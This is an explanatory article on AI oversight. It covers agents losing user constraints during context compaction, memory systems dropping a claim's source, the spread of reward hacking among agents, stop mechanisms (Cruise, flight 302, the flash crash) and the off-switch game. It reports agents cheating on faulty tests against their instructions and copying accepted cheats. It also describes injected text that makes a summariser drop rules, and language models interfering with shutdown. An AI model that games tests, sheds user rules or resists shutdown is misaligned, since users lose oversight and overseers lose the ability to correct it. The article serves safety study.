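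Salle and colleagues also examined 44 real coding sessions and found that the next summary kept 81% of users' constraints, compared with 17% in Wang and colleagues' test. Part of the difference is that more than a third of the constraints in the real sessions described features to build, and summaries lost only 6% of those. They lost 37% of the instructions about what not to do or touch, and 36% of those about how to work. Such limits are often a user's only way to supervise an agent between messages.

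In the study's rebuilding task, however, the agents that cheated had started before the first compaction, while the rules were still in their context, so losing the rules can't explain why they started. Salle and colleagues suggest that breaking a rule may even cause its loss, since an agent that is already breaking a rule may have little incentive to restate it in a summary. Compaction clearly caused violations in the controlled tests, but it is still uncertain how often it does so in long, realistic work.

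The most effective remedies in these studies keep instructions out of the summary. Wang and colleagues used a separate step to extract the user's constraints and attach them to the compacted text, which preserved more than 90% of them. Asking the summariser to pay attention to constraints preserved less than 40% in long chats. Chen's version, pinning, copies the rule back after each compaction. This cut violations to zero and used about 47 tokens per rule, though Chen also describes cases where simple pinning fails. Placing the rule in the system message, a block of standing instructions that many harnesses never compact, also prevented the loss. An approval gate built into the harness would not depend on the summary.

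Rules also need protection because an attacker can cause their loss. An agent's working text contains web pages and documents written by outsiders, and one of these may contain a hidden instruction for the summariser to leave out a rule. Chen found that refining the wording of such an instruction raised violations from 0% to 65% in a model that had resisted the standard version.

### What long-term memory leaves out

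Many harnesses also save notes for later sessions. Shah and Kathrotia describe how flaws pass from one store to another. They point out that one large file can fill the working text and trigger an early compaction into a summary. If software then extracts memories from that summary, they warn, a paraphrasing error becomes a stored fact. Clearing the working text no longer removes the error, and neither does a rollback that restores only the agent's files.

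*When Memory Becomes Authority* (Zhan, Guo and colleagues, 2026) measures how often memory software drops the limits on how a claim may be used, a loss called authority collapse. In one of the paper's examples, the note "The user lives in Seattle" can come from the user or a third party, but the agent may change the user's profile only if the user said it.

Zhan and colleagues built 350 pairs in which only the source of the claim differed. Loss of the necessary limits was widespread, but the systems more often failed to store the claim at all. On average, they failed to store 74% of the claims from an unauthorised source, stored 18% without the limits and stored 8% with them. The 18% was low mostly because the systems forgot so many claims. When the researchers required them to keep the claim, the share stored without its limits rose to 56%.

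The researchers tested how agents used such notes by giving them the claim without its source and a task that depended on it. The agents took the same action almost equally often whether it was forbidden (50.3% of unauthorised cases) or correct (49.4% of authorised cases). Naming the source in the note reduced forbidden actions only to 40.5% of unauthorised cases, while a separate label stating what the claim could authorise reduced them to between 3% and 6%. In a complete system that assigned the labels automatically, forbidden actions fell from 59 in 350 cases to none, and the agents completed as many legitimate tasks as before.

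A stored claim can lose the doubt attached to it, just as it can lose its source. *Manufactured Confidence* (2026) describes memory software that turned a casual, hedged remark into a firm, dated note that someone named Alice was an administrator. She was not, and agents that read the note gave her access she should not have had. They almost never did so when the note described the claim as recorded but never verified. An explicit warning about a claim may work better than naming its source. But such a warning does not protect against an attacker who states the falsehood confidently from the start.

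Memory can deteriorate even when everything that goes into it is correct. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (2026) tested GPT-5.4 on 19 visual puzzles that it solved every time without any memory. Its accuracy fell after it built up notes from puzzles with correct solutions and repeatedly rewrote them. In some other tasks, agents with repeatedly rewritten notes ended up doing worse than agents with no notes. The source material had not changed, so the rewriting must have introduced the flaws.

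### From one agent to another

When agents share a file, a flaw in one agent can spread to others. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on how cheating spreads this way. Each agent had to solve a programming problem, but one of the tests for its code expected a wrong answer, so correct code always failed. The instructions forbade code written just to satisfy particular tests and told agents to report a task they could not complete as specified. Vaid counted an agent as cheating if it got past the faulty test anyway.

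Agents that worked alone cheated in 7% of cases. Vaid then put them in teams with a shared record, which showed each member's code from the previous round and whether an automatic check had accepted it. In the first round, 33% cheated even though the record was still empty. Vaid traced this to one sentence in the team's instructions, which stated that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests. Among single agents, 30 of 68 cheated when given this sentence, compared with 4 of 68 when given an empty record without the sentence.

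Once the record showed a teammate's cheat as accepted, 94% of the agents that saw it cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. The flaw began in one test. The automatic check labeled it "accepted", and the record made that label visible to the whole team. In their written reasoning, agents often cited the acceptance as a reason for copying the cheat.

A reviewer who rejects the cheat removes that apparent permission, but later agents can still see the code and copy it. When the record added that an audit had reversed the acceptance and penalised the teammate, copying fell from 96% to 68%. In another experiment, an AI reviewer read the code and approved only 1 of 172 cheats. Of the 172 agents that then saw the cheat, nearly always labelled "rejected", 59 (34%) still cheated, compared with 94% after an acceptance. This was still about five times the rate among agents working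 alone. Vaid did not test whether deleting the rejected code from the record would have stopped the copying.

The cheating also spread without any labels. Vaid built networks of 256 agents, each of which saw the code of six neighbours, and planted one cheater and 64 honest agents. On the first problem, the share of agents cheating rose from 11% in the first round after the planted cheat to 30% three rounds later. The share was 44% among agents with at least one cheating neighbour, compared with 2% among the rest.

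The rule-breaking did not always last. When the networks moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. In a separate experiment, agents that continued in the same conversation cheated on a new problem in 70% of cases if they had seen an accepted cheat, and in 32% if they had first seen an empty record. When a fresh agent took over with only written notes, the figures were 39% and 32%. Most of the effect seems to have depended on the earlier text still being in the agent's context.

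Models differed widely in how they responded to accepted cheats. The model gpt-5.6-luna, which ran about four-fifths of the agents, copied them, as did the other OpenAI models and two small open ones. Claude Opus 5.5 never did, and it reported the faulty test in all 84 cases. This ranking may depend on the setting, however, because Vaid cites another study in which the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 copied such cheats far more often than GPT-5.5. All of Vaid's tasks were programming problems with one faulty test, and Vaid planted the first cheat in most of the experiments, so the results don't show how often a first cheat would arise in a team of agents at a real company.

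Warnings from honest agents worked best when they came early. When an unlabelled record contained one cheater, 61 of 80 agents cheated. A message in the team chat that named the faulty test and the rule reduced this to 12, and a second warning reduced it to 2. Once the system had accepted the cheat, 82% of agents cheated despite a warning.

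## The argument that oversight comes too late

In Vaid's experiments, warnings lost most of their effect once the system had accepted a cheat. Some writers on AI governance argue more generally that by the time people stop a system, review its result or read its log, the flaw that leads to harm is already in place. In the strictest version of this argument, all three tools fail as soon as the system's state is flawed.

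### The premises and who defends them

The strict version has three premises:

1. The harm comes from the flawed state.
2. A stop acts on the system's movement, a reviewer on its output and a record on its past. None of them acts on the state.
3. A tool that neither inspects nor changes the state cannot prevent the harm that the state causes.

If all of this is true, none of the tools can prevent the harm. In the benefits example, a person could halt the software, countersign the repayment order or log the calculation, and the word "weekly" would still be in the claimant's record.

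Ciappa, in *Most AI Governance Is Still Observational*, comes closest to this version of the argument. He writes that a system can pass an audit and "still execute under invalid state conditions", and that it can log a catastrophe perfectly. He wants systems to check their current state, and the limits that apply in it, before each action. His article reports no measurements, and he has a commercial interest in the conclusion because his consultancy sells an architecture that it advertises as controlling state.

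An article published by ISACA, an association for IT auditors and security specialists, makes a milder case. It accepts that companies need audit trails but objects that "proof alone is retrospective". Suppose an employee asks an AI assistant to summarise a sensitive transaction, and the assistant retrieves documents the employee is not cleared to read. A log would reveal the breach only afterwards, whereas a check between retrieval and answer could remove the documents or block the answer. The article therefore counts stopping as a useful control if it happens before the action. It also concedes that most organisations have not yet worked out how to build in such a check.

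Manheim and Homewood make this argument most carefully, concluding that preventive oversight "ultimately requires control". They count a stop button as control, so their criticism applies only to review after the event.

### Harm usually needs further steps

A flawed state is rarely enough to cause harm by itself. In the inbox experiment by Wang and colleagues, most sessions that lost the instruction to wait ended without deletions. Suppose a company's records contain a false bank account number for a supplier. The company loses money only if its software orders a payment and the bank carries it out. An employee who blocks the payment prevents the loss even if nobody has corrected the number. The third premise is therefore false as a general rule. But the false number stays in the records, so someone will have to block the next payment too.

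The second premise also depends on what "state" means. If the state includes the plan and the current permissions, a person who halts an agent or refuses an approval changes it. The premise is more plausible if it means only that these tools do not change the false item itself.

*ReplayRCA* (Canale and Soulis, 2026) measured how much a single intervention can achieve when an agent is heading for failure. The agents handled refunds, product recalls and stock corrections for a simulated online retailer. The tasks contained traps, such as an outdated policy filed alongside the current one. A second AI model, acting as supervisor, followed recordings of the agents' work. Before each irreversible action, it could let the agent proceed or substitute a different action. It could intervene only once and did not know how the run had ended. After the intervention, the original agent carried on alone.

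To exclude lucky recoveries, the researchers also restarted each run at the same point with the agent's own action. In 62 runs that had reliably failed, one intervention raised the success rate by 31 to 46 percentage points over these restarts, depending on the supervisor.

In a companion test, models studied a finished run and chose one action to replace. Some replacements made the agent read something it had skipped, which changed the information it was working from. Others only redid the faulty operation. The two kinds worked about equally well, raising success by 41 and 47 points, though they were used on different mixes of tasks. It seems an overseer can often rescue a task without first correcting the agent's understanding of the situation. In five of the 62 cases, however, none of the 13 models found a replacement that worked.

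An intervention can also come too early. GPT-6.1 Sol raised success by 45 points when it studied finished runs but by only 31 when it supervised runs live. In live supervision, it tended to step in early and make the agent read a document, but the agent could still make its mistake afterwards. These results concern AI supervisors and deliberately small agents, so they can't show how well human supervisors would do.

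### What reviewers know and what records reveal

A reviewer judges an output but may know things that the system does not. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, studied a child welfare hotline in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where call workers decide which reports of possible neglect or abuse to investigate. Starting in August 2016, software gave them a risk score from 1 to 20, calculated from public records. If the estimated risk that the county would have to remove a child from home was high enough, the system recommended an investigation, and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

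The county later discovered that some database queries had returned zero where the records contained other values, a technical fault that put wrong inputs into the calculation. De-Arteaga and colleagues recalculated the scores and compared them with what the workers had seen and done. The workers were less likely to follow a recommendation when the score was wrong, even when they needed approval to override it.

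This is direct evidence against the idea that reviewers can only pass along a system's mistakes. The workers had heard the call or read what the caller reported, and they could look up the family's records themselves, which probably helped. But most of the errors in the scores were small, and the study doesn't show that workers caught every serious one.

Many reviewers have no such independent source. For instance, Anthropic's staff held the same false belief about internet access as the models they were testing. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) argues that people can't reliably catch agents' errors by reviewing outputs alone. Even an attentive reviewer may see the wrong level of detail. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) points out that a user who approves an agent's general plan cannot catch a wrong value in one of its later commands.

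Even after harm has happened, a record can lead people to correct other cases. If a log shows that a false entry came from a particular import, staff can search for others from that import before the system uses them. Some harm can also be reversed. Manheim and Homewood mention that banks sometimes discover fraud only after a payment has gone through, but still in time to reverse it. They add that later review gives managers a reason to reduce risks in advance and can warn other companies.

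Records can also hide an error. Predictive policing software sends officers to areas where it predicts crime. The officers record more offences there because they are present, and the new data then seem to confirm the forecast. Someone who checks the forecasts only against those records may never find the flaw.

### Preventing, limiting and repairing harm

An oversight tool that comes too late to prevent harm may still limit it or help people repair it. When Summer Yue stopped her email agent, it had already deleted some messages, but she could still protect the rest of her inbox. A complete record of the deletions could have helped her identify which messages to restore.

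A simple formula estimates how much harm people avert through prevention and limitation together:

**share of harm prevented = chance that someone notices the flaw in time × chance that the person then acts rightly × share of the harm still avoidable**

Suppose that 100 cases contain a flaw and that each would cause 1,000 euros of damage if nobody intervened. Someone notices the flaw in time in 20 cases and takes the right action in 80% of those, which leaves 16. By then, half of the damage in each case has already occurred, so each intervention saves 500 euros. The total saving is 8,000 of the 100,000 euros:

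0.2 × 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.08

In this illustration, oversight prevents 8% of the harm. If everyone who noticed a flaw acted rightly, that would rise only to 10%. If people noticed it early enough to avoid all of the damage, it would be 16%, and if they noticed every flaw, it would be 40%. The result can't exceed the lowest of the three rates, which here is the share of flaws people notice. A company therefore gains little from training people to respond well if they seldom notice a flaw.

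The chance of acting rightly applies only to cases where somebody has noticed the flaw, and the avoidable share only to cases where that person also acts rightly, so multiplying them doesn't assume that they are independent. Cases that could cause much more damage than others need more weight in the averages.

Each tool affects the figures differently:

| Tool | Noticing the flaw | Acting rightly | Harm still avoidable |
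|---|---|---|---|
| Stop | No direct effect | Lets a person act without a full diagnosis | Saves whatever has not yet happened |
| Second reviewer | Adds another chance to notice | Gives a second person the power to refuse | Nearly all of it, if the system waits for the review |
| Record | Helps mainly with later cases | Shows what needs correcting | Often little in the recorded case, more in later ones |

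Stopping an AI system does little good when the damage is instant and permanent, because even an alert overseer can prevent almost none of it once the system has acted. *Regulating AI Agents* (2026) warns that emergency switches and rollbacks may not work for agents that take consequential, irreversible actions.

*How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) describes similar conditions in words. Reviewers need usable evidence, enough time to examine it, and both the permission and the ability to change what happens. Otherwise, their approval is largely a formality. The multiplication expresses the same idea, because the result is zero if any figure is zero.

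Organisations can measure at least part of this. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends inserting known errors among the actions awaiting approval and counting how many the reviewers catch. But Mitchell and colleagues describe how people who approve many requests stop paying close attention, and how prolonged use of automated systems weakens the skills they need to spot mistakes. A company that tests its reviewers in their first month could therefore overestimate what they will catch a year later.

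Responding well to a problem is sometimes harder than noticing it. In the live test by Canale and Soulis, the supervisors intervened in at least 59 of the 62 failing runs and rarely interrupted runs that were going to succeed. Yet they raised the success rate by less than half. They often took the wrong action or intervened at the wrong moment.

The formula also leaves out the harm that a mistaken intervention can add. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) recounts the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away, but the control room had no direct indicator of the water level in the reactor. The operators inferred it from another tank, which stayed full, and wrongly concluded that there was too much water. They shut off the emergency pumps, which had correctly started automatically, and more than a third of the reactor's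 uranium core melted. A fuller calculation would subtract such damage, along with the harm from unnecessary interruptions.

### The SCHUFA ruling

Oversight can also come too late because the decisive step happened in another organisation. The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) dealt with such a case in *OQ v Land Hessen* (C-634/21, 2023), known as the SCHUFA ruling. SCHUFA is a German company that calculates how likely people are to repay their debts and sells the scores to banks and other clients. A lender refused a loan to a woman, OQ, after receiving negative information about her from SCHUFA. She asked SCHUFA to show her the data it held about her and to erase entries she considered wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and the general method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It added that its clients, not SCHUFA, made the actual decisions.

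The case depended on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law. In principle, it prohibits decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. SCHUFA calculated the score automatically, but a bank issued the refusal. The court therefore had to determine whether the score was itself a decision or only preparation for one.

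It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision when the recipient "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that had referred the case, a low score led banks to refuse a consumer loan in almost all cases. The judges also wanted to close a gap in legal protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, SCHUFA would not have to explain its calculation under the rules on automated decisions. The bank might have to explain the calculation but generally would not have the information to do so.

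Such scoring is therefore lawful only under one of three exceptions: it is necessary for a contract between the person and the company that makes the decision, a law with suitable safeguards authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. The safeguards must include at least the right to obtain human intervention, to state one's point of view and to contest the decision. The CJEU left it to the German court to examine whether German law provided a valid exception. It did not decide whether OQ's data were wrong. The ruling may not cover a score that a bank treats as one consideration among many.

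The case supports part of the argument about timing. A bank employee who sees only a low number has almost no chance of noticing a false entry behind it, so a human signature on the refusal adds little. *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* (Ji, 2026) argues more broadly that AI systems often gain authority before any final decision, when they turn a person's need or merit into a number. But the court's ruling still gives people a right to human intervention at the company that holds the data and can correct it.

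### Green's objection to oversight rules

Ben Green, who studies how governments use algorithms, makes a more radical criticism. He surveyed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and found that they expect oversight that research suggests people cannot perform. As a result, he argues, the policies give a false sense of security and legitimise faulty or controversial algorithms without fixing their problems.

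Oversight could prevent some harm in each case and still increase the total if it leads to the adoption of a system that would otherwise be rejected. Suppose a government would reject a system expected to cause 100 units of harm a year, but accepts it once a rule requires a person to approve every decision. If that person prevents 8% of the harm, the public suffers 92 units that it would otherwise have avoided. But if the existing procedure causes more than 92 units, as a slow or prejudiced one might, adopting the system reduces harm.

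De-Arteaga and colleagues' findings are some evidence against Green's view, since the hotline workers did what he doubts people can do. But the workers had independent information and the freedom to disagree, and many oversight rules guarantee neither. Mitchell and colleagues share much of Green's diagnosis but want developers and employers to make oversight workable. They propose deliberate pauses that prompt people to think, rotation between tasks and training to recognise fatigue. Testing is needed to find out whether these measures would raise detection rates enough.

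Green would also keep human oversight, but he would require an agency to show that using an algorithm is appropriate and that evidence supports the planned oversight, and then to obtain public approval before adopting the algorithm. The strongest part of his case is that an agency should not be able to justify a doubtful system just by assigning someone to watch it. The concern is still current. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, observes that human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard in American policy on government AI.

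### Elish's moral crumple zone

An overseer who can't prevent much harm may still be blamed for it. Elish calls such a person a "moral crumple zone". A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. She argues that the nearest human operator of a complex automated system can absorb the blame and so protect the technology's reputation, even if that person had little control over the system.

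Less than two weeks after the Three Mile Island accident, a front-page headline in the *Los Angeles Times* blamed the accident primarily on human error. The operators had made serious mistakes, but managers had ignored recurring problems with clogged filters, and engineers had designed a control room that hid crucial information. Elish sees the same pattern in the 2018 crash in Arizona in which a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian. Investigators reported that the software had failed to recognise the woman as a pedestrian and that Uber's system had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking. Within days of the crash, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the safety driver might face charges. The driver, who had been looking down before the collision, pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

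The EU AI Act could put overseers in a similar position. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (2026) cites the legal scholar Fink, who warns that the overseer assigned under Article 14 may become a "liability sponge" for failures that nobody in that role could realistically prevent.

Blame does not always fall on the operator, as Elish herself shows with the Therac-25, a radiation therapy machine that gave patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The machine indicated to technicians that it had not delivered a dose when it had, so they repeated the treatment. Patients and families sued the manufacturer, and the press reported a computer error. Elish suggests blame fell on the manufacturer and the machine partly because the facts emerged slowly, and investigators had traced the fault to the manufacturer before the accidents became widely known. She also limits her argument to public perceptions of blame,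 not legal liability.

Unfair blame also does not prove that oversight is ineffective. An overseer may prevent many accidents and still receive too much blame for the one that happens. Better records are part of the remedy. If a log names the person who approved an action but omits what they could see, that person is easy to blame. Preserving the information on their screen could show that they had no way to detect the flaw.

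## Stopping a running system

A person who sees an AI agent deleting the wrong files can stop it without knowing whether the cause is a lost instruction, a false record or a bad plan. Stopping the agent prevents further action but leaves the system's state as it was at that moment, including the flaw.

If a benefits agency halts its software at noon, a false pay period already in a claimant's record stays there. The repayment order she received that morning remains in force, and the halt does not extend her deadline to pay.

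Stopping a system may also not stop work it has already passed on. An agent may have scheduled emails, submitted payments to a bank or started other agents on separate computers. Whoever stops the agent has to recall or halt these individually.

### How many actions come before the halt

Even a reliable stop takes effect late, because somebody has to notice the problem and react, and the system then needs time to halt. For a system that acts at a steady rate,

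**actions completed before the halt = rate × (time to notice + time to react + time to halt)**

Suppose an agent starts making 5 wrong changes a second to customer records. An employee needs 20 seconds to notice and 10 seconds to find and press the stop button, and the software takes 2 seconds to shut down. By then the agent has made 5 × 32 = 160 wrong changes.

An instant shutdown would have saved only 10 of those records, while noticing the problem in half the time would have saved 50. Limiting the agent to one change every four seconds would have reduced the total to 8. A speed limit may therefore protect more records than a faster shutdown, but it also slows all the agent's correct work.

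Real delays can be much longer. Summer Yue's email agent kept running despite the messages from her phone, so the time to halt it included her run to the computer. In 2012, faulty software at the trading firm Knight Capital sent orders for about 45 minutes. The formula also counts actions rather than damage, so it can mislead if the first action is the worst one, such as deleting the only backup.

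### Stop categories and safe states

Engineers have long distinguished between ways of stopping a machine. The international standard IEC 60204-1, described in IEC's *Safety of machinery* (2016), covers the electrical equipment of machines that are not carried by hand during use. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page in a robot maker's manual, summarises the standard's three stop categories. The standard does not cover office software, so the right-hand column is only an analogy.

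| Category | What happens to the machine | Rough counterpart for an AI agent |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | It loses power at once | The program ends immediately, even in the middle of a step |
| 1 | It comes to a controlled halt and then loses power | The agent completes or cancels its current step, then the program ends and loses its access |
| 2 | It comes to a controlled halt and keeps its power | The agent is suspended but keeps its memory, plan and access |

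According to *Stop Category*, a page by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, stop categories 0 and 1 are suitable for shutting down a machine when there is danger, but category 2 is only for changing the operating mode. Category 2 leaves the power on, so the machine can start moving again.

Category 0 is the fastest option but may leave a job half done. An agent moving money between two accounts could stop after debiting one and before crediting the other, unless the database treats both entries as a single transaction. Category 1 avoids this by letting the system finish in an orderly way, but until it finishes, people have to rely on the control system they are trying to stop. If that system has false information, the orderly stop may cause harm.

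Article 14 of the AI Act leaves open what counts as a safe state, and the answer depends on what the system does. A stationary car is safe in a parking bay but not on a railway crossing, and in a traffic lane it may block an ambulance. Developers of driverless cars aim for a "minimal risk condition". Koopman (2024) points out in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash* that, despite its name, this is a stable, stopped condition that reduces the risk of a crash, but not necessarily to the lowest possible level.

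Halting a market prevents trades at distorted prices, but it also prevents people from selling what they own, and some may turn to exchanges that are still open. A short halt during which traders can still enter and cancel orders may be safer than closing the market for the day.

A benefits agency can freeze its ledger in seconds without physically endangering anyone, but if the freeze also stops payments, some claimants will miss their rent. It would usually be safer to keep paying the last verified amounts while suspending repayment orders and their deadlines, though new applicants would still be left without a decision. The agency should decide before an emergency which functions will continue, because if staff have only a single button that halts everything, they can't keep any of them running.

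### The robotaxi that moved again

On the night of 2 October 2023, a driver in San Francisco hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The taxi began braking a quarter of a second before it struck her at 18.6 mph (30 km/h), then ran over her with its left front wheel. It stopped less than two seconds later, but within a tenth of a second it moved forward again to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres).

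Cruise's (2024) report to California's utilities regulator includes an analysis that the company commissioned from the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent traced the second movement to two errors in the car's information. Just before the impact, only the woman's raised leg was in view of the laser sensors that the collision software relied on, so the software located her beside the car and classified the crash as a side impact. A frontal impact would have triggered an emergency stop, but after a side impact the car was supposed to stop in the outermost lane. Although the car was already in that lane, the software did not accept the spot because its map mislabeled the lane's edge.

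Exponent found no hardware failure or software fault that could have contributed. It also found that the software's trouble recognising the woman as a pedestrian made no difference at this stage, because the car responded the same way to a collision with anything other than a vehicle. The wrong location was enough to make the car pull over instead of making an emergency stop.

The first halt resembled a category 2 stop, since the car still had power and its software could start it again. The software then did so, based on its diagnosis of the collision. The final halt came from a simpler signal and did not depend on diagnosing the collision correctly. The woman's body resisted the car's motion, and one rear wheel began to turn out of step with the others. The software registered this as a malfunction 5.8 seconds after the impact, and the car was at rest at 8.8 seconds. Koopman notes that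 the car might otherwise have dragged her up to 100 feet.

Remote staff in Arizona connected to the car within five seconds of the impact, but it was already dragging the woman, and their video seems to have been slightly delayed. The second movement lasted about seven seconds, so they had almost no time to understand the situation and intervene. Koopman therefore recommends that after a collision a car wait briefly for remote staff and stay still until the position of everyone nearby is clear, including anyone who may be underneath. Koopman also suggests that the design may have favoured moving because Cruise had faced heavy criticism for stranded cars that blocked traffic. But waiting a minute or so after a collision would add little to that problem.

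The final stop left the woman trapped under the car, with a tyre on at least one of her legs. Emergency crews arrived about eight minutes after the crash and asked the remote staff to keep the car still until they had freed her. A bystander had called the crews, and Koopman found no indication that Cruise or its contractors had done so.

Stopping this car also did not change the software in the others. Cruise kept its fleet running, and its chief executive described the accident as an extremely rare event. California's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended the company's driverless permits on 24 October, and Cruise recalled 950 vehicles in November.

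### The cutout switches on flight 302

People can stop a system and still be unable to recover from what it has already done. On 10 March 2019, Ethiopian Airlines flight 302, a Boeing 737 MAX, crashed about six minutes after take-off from Addis Ababa, killing all 157 people on board. The plane's automation, which was conventional rather than AI, acted on a false input. Shortly after take-off, one of the two sensors that measure the angle between the wings and the oncoming air jumped to 74.5°, while the other never showed more than 15.3°.

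A control function called MCAS used readings from the faulty sensor, so it responded as if the aircraft's nose were dangerously high. It pushed the nose down by moving the stabiliser, an adjustable horizontal surface at the tail. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Bureau of Ethiopia's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Preliminary Report* (2019) gives the stabiliser's position in units, and a lower number means a more nose-down setting. The setting at take-off was 5.6.

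| Time | Event | Position afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 05:40:00 | First automatic nose-down command | 2.1 |
| 05:40:12 | Pilots adjust the stabiliser electrically | 2.4 |
| 05:40:20 | Second automatic command | 0.4 |
| 05:40:28 | Pilots adjust it again | 2.3 |
| 05:40:35 | First officer calls for the cutout switches | 2.3 |
| 05:40:41 | Third automatic command, without effect | 2.3 |
| 05:43:11 | Two brief electric adjustments, from 2.1 | 2.3 |
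| 05:43:20 | Fourth automatic command | 1.0 |

The cutout switches disconnect the electric motor that moves the stabiliser. They worked, and the third MCAS command had no effect. But the stabiliser stayed close to where MCAS had put it, so the pilots had to keep pulling on their control columns to hold the nose up. The switches had also disabled the pilots' own electric controls, which used the same motor. As Aviation Week's *ET302 Interim Report Fingers MAX Flight-Control System, Offers No Analysis* explains, this left the crew with only a hand-operated wheel to move the stabiliser.

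The first officer tried the wheel and reported that it was not working. The engines were still near take-off power, and the indicated airspeed on the captain's side rose from about 305 to 340 knots, the aircraft's maximum operating speed. At higher speeds, the air presses harder on the tail, which makes the wheel more difficult to turn. FlightGlobal reports that the final inquiry described the manual forces as "unbearable" and concluded that the crew had most likely been looking for another way to relieve them. The captain called "Put them up", apparently meaning the switches. Reconnecting the motor restored the pilots' electric controls but also reconnected MCAS, which was still receiving the false sensor reading. The next MCAS command sent the aircraft into its final dive.

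The order of the steps mattered. After a similar crash in Indonesia in 2018, the US aviation authority noted in an emergency directive that pilots could use the electric controls to relieve the forces before switching those controls off. The Ethiopian crew had corrected only part of the movement when they switched them off. They had very little time to do more, because MCAS intervened again about five seconds after each adjustment, while a false stall warning shook the captain's controls.

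The same problem can arise in an office where an agent and the staff share one administrator account. Locking that account stops the agent but may also prevent the staff from restoring files the agent changed. The staff need a separate way to make repairs, and they should test whether it works while the system is halted.

### The five-second pause of May 2010

In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, US share prices plunged and largely recovered within minutes. According to FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators*, a trade-press account of the official investigation, a fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Mini contracts between 2:32 and 2:45 pm. E-Minis are futures on the S&P 500 share index, traded on the Chicago exchange CME. Many potential buyers withdrew, and by 2:45:28 standing orders to buy a large fund that tracks the same index had fallen to a quarter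 of their morning level.

At that moment an automatic safeguard paused E-Mini trading for five seconds. Duffy (2010), the exchange's executive chairman, told the US Senate that the price had just fallen by 12.75 points in about half a second, on sales of 1,100 contracts. The exchange could not leave the pause to an employee, because no person could have responded in time. If sales had continued at that pace, traders would have sold another 70,000 contracts in 32 seconds, twice as many as the fund's program had sold in 13 minutes, although such a burst would probably not have lasted that long.

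Prices stabilised when trading resumed at 2:45:33, according to the regulators' report, as quoted by Drum (2010). Slides that the US securities regulator, the SEC (2010), presented later that month also date the start of the rebound to the pause. CME Group (2010) attributes the effect to traders being able to enter, change or cancel orders during the five-second pause, which gave buyers a chance to return before the next trade.

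The pause did not stop the fund's program or change its instructions, and the program kept selling into the rising market until 2:51. The urgent problem was a shortage of buy orders, which other traders and their programs could correct while trading was suspended because the order system stayed on. A market halt of this kind resembles a category 2 stop, which is unsuitable for a machine in danger but helped here because it left those traders connected.

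One event can't prove that prices would have kept falling without the pause, and CME has an interest in crediting its own safeguard. The pause covered only the futures, and at about 2:45 a second crisis began in individual shares, some of which traded for as little as a penny. FOW's *US plan to prevent another Flash Crash* reports that an official advisory committee thought the pause had worked well but warned that five seconds might be too short after major news. If the news is bad and true, buyers may have good reason to stay away, and the lower price is not an error that a pause could correct.

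### The off-switch game

The car, the aircraft and the trading system could not weigh whether to accept a stop, but a more capable system might, because it can't complete its task once somebody has switched it off. In some experiments, language models have interfered with attempts to shut them down, though how often depended heavily on the model and its instructions.

Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Anca Dragan, Pieter Abbeel and Stuart Russell analysed a robot's incentive to let itself be switched off in *The Off-Switch Game* (2017). In the game, the robot can take an action at once, switch itself off, or wait and let a person decide whether to allow the action or switch it off. The person knows the action's value to them, *U*, but the robot has only a probability distribution over the possible values of *U*. Being switched off has a value of 0.

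If the robot acts at once, the expected value is E[*U*]. If it waits for a person who always decides correctly, the person allows the action when *U* is positive and switches the robot off when *U* is negative, so the expected value is E[max(*U*, 0)]. This can't be lower than either E[*U*] or 0. A robot designed to maximise *U* therefore loses nothing by leaving the switch working, and it gains if it assigns some probability to both positive and negative values of *U*.

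Suppose the robot gives the action a 60% chance of being worth +10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10. Acting at once has an expected value of 6 − 4 = 2, while waiting has an expected value of 6, because the person would prevent the bad outcome.

People also make mistakes. Let *p* be the robot's estimate of the chance that the action is good, and *q* the chance that the person makes the wrong decision. In this example, acting at once is worth 10(2*p* − 1) and waiting is worth 10(*p* − *q*). Waiting is better than acting if

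***q* < 1 − *p***

The robot should wait only if the person is less likely to be wrong than the robot estimates itself to be. At *p* = 0.6, it would accept supervision by someone who is wrong in up to 40% of cases, but at *p* = 0.99 the person's error rate would have to be below 1%.

The robot's estimate of whether an action is good is part of its state and may be wrong. A false record can make the robot 99% certain that a harmful action is good. If the person overseeing it errs in 2% of cases, its calculation then favours acting without waiting for that person. The robot therefore has the weakest incentive to accept a stop when people most need to stop it.

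Ryan Carey makes a related criticism in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2018). In cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a machine learns what a person wants from the person's behaviour. Carey constructs scenarios in which a programmer makes a mistake in the machine's assumptions about rewards, and the machine loses its incentive to follow a shutdown command. The argument for accepting the off switch depends on the command giving the machine information about which actions are valuable. If the machine's starting beliefs are wrong in certain ways, the command gives it nothing useful.

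Bayes' rule shows how this can happen. After a stop command, the machine's belief in a hypothesis *h* should be

**P(*h* | stop) = P(stop | *h*) × P(*h*) / P(stop)**

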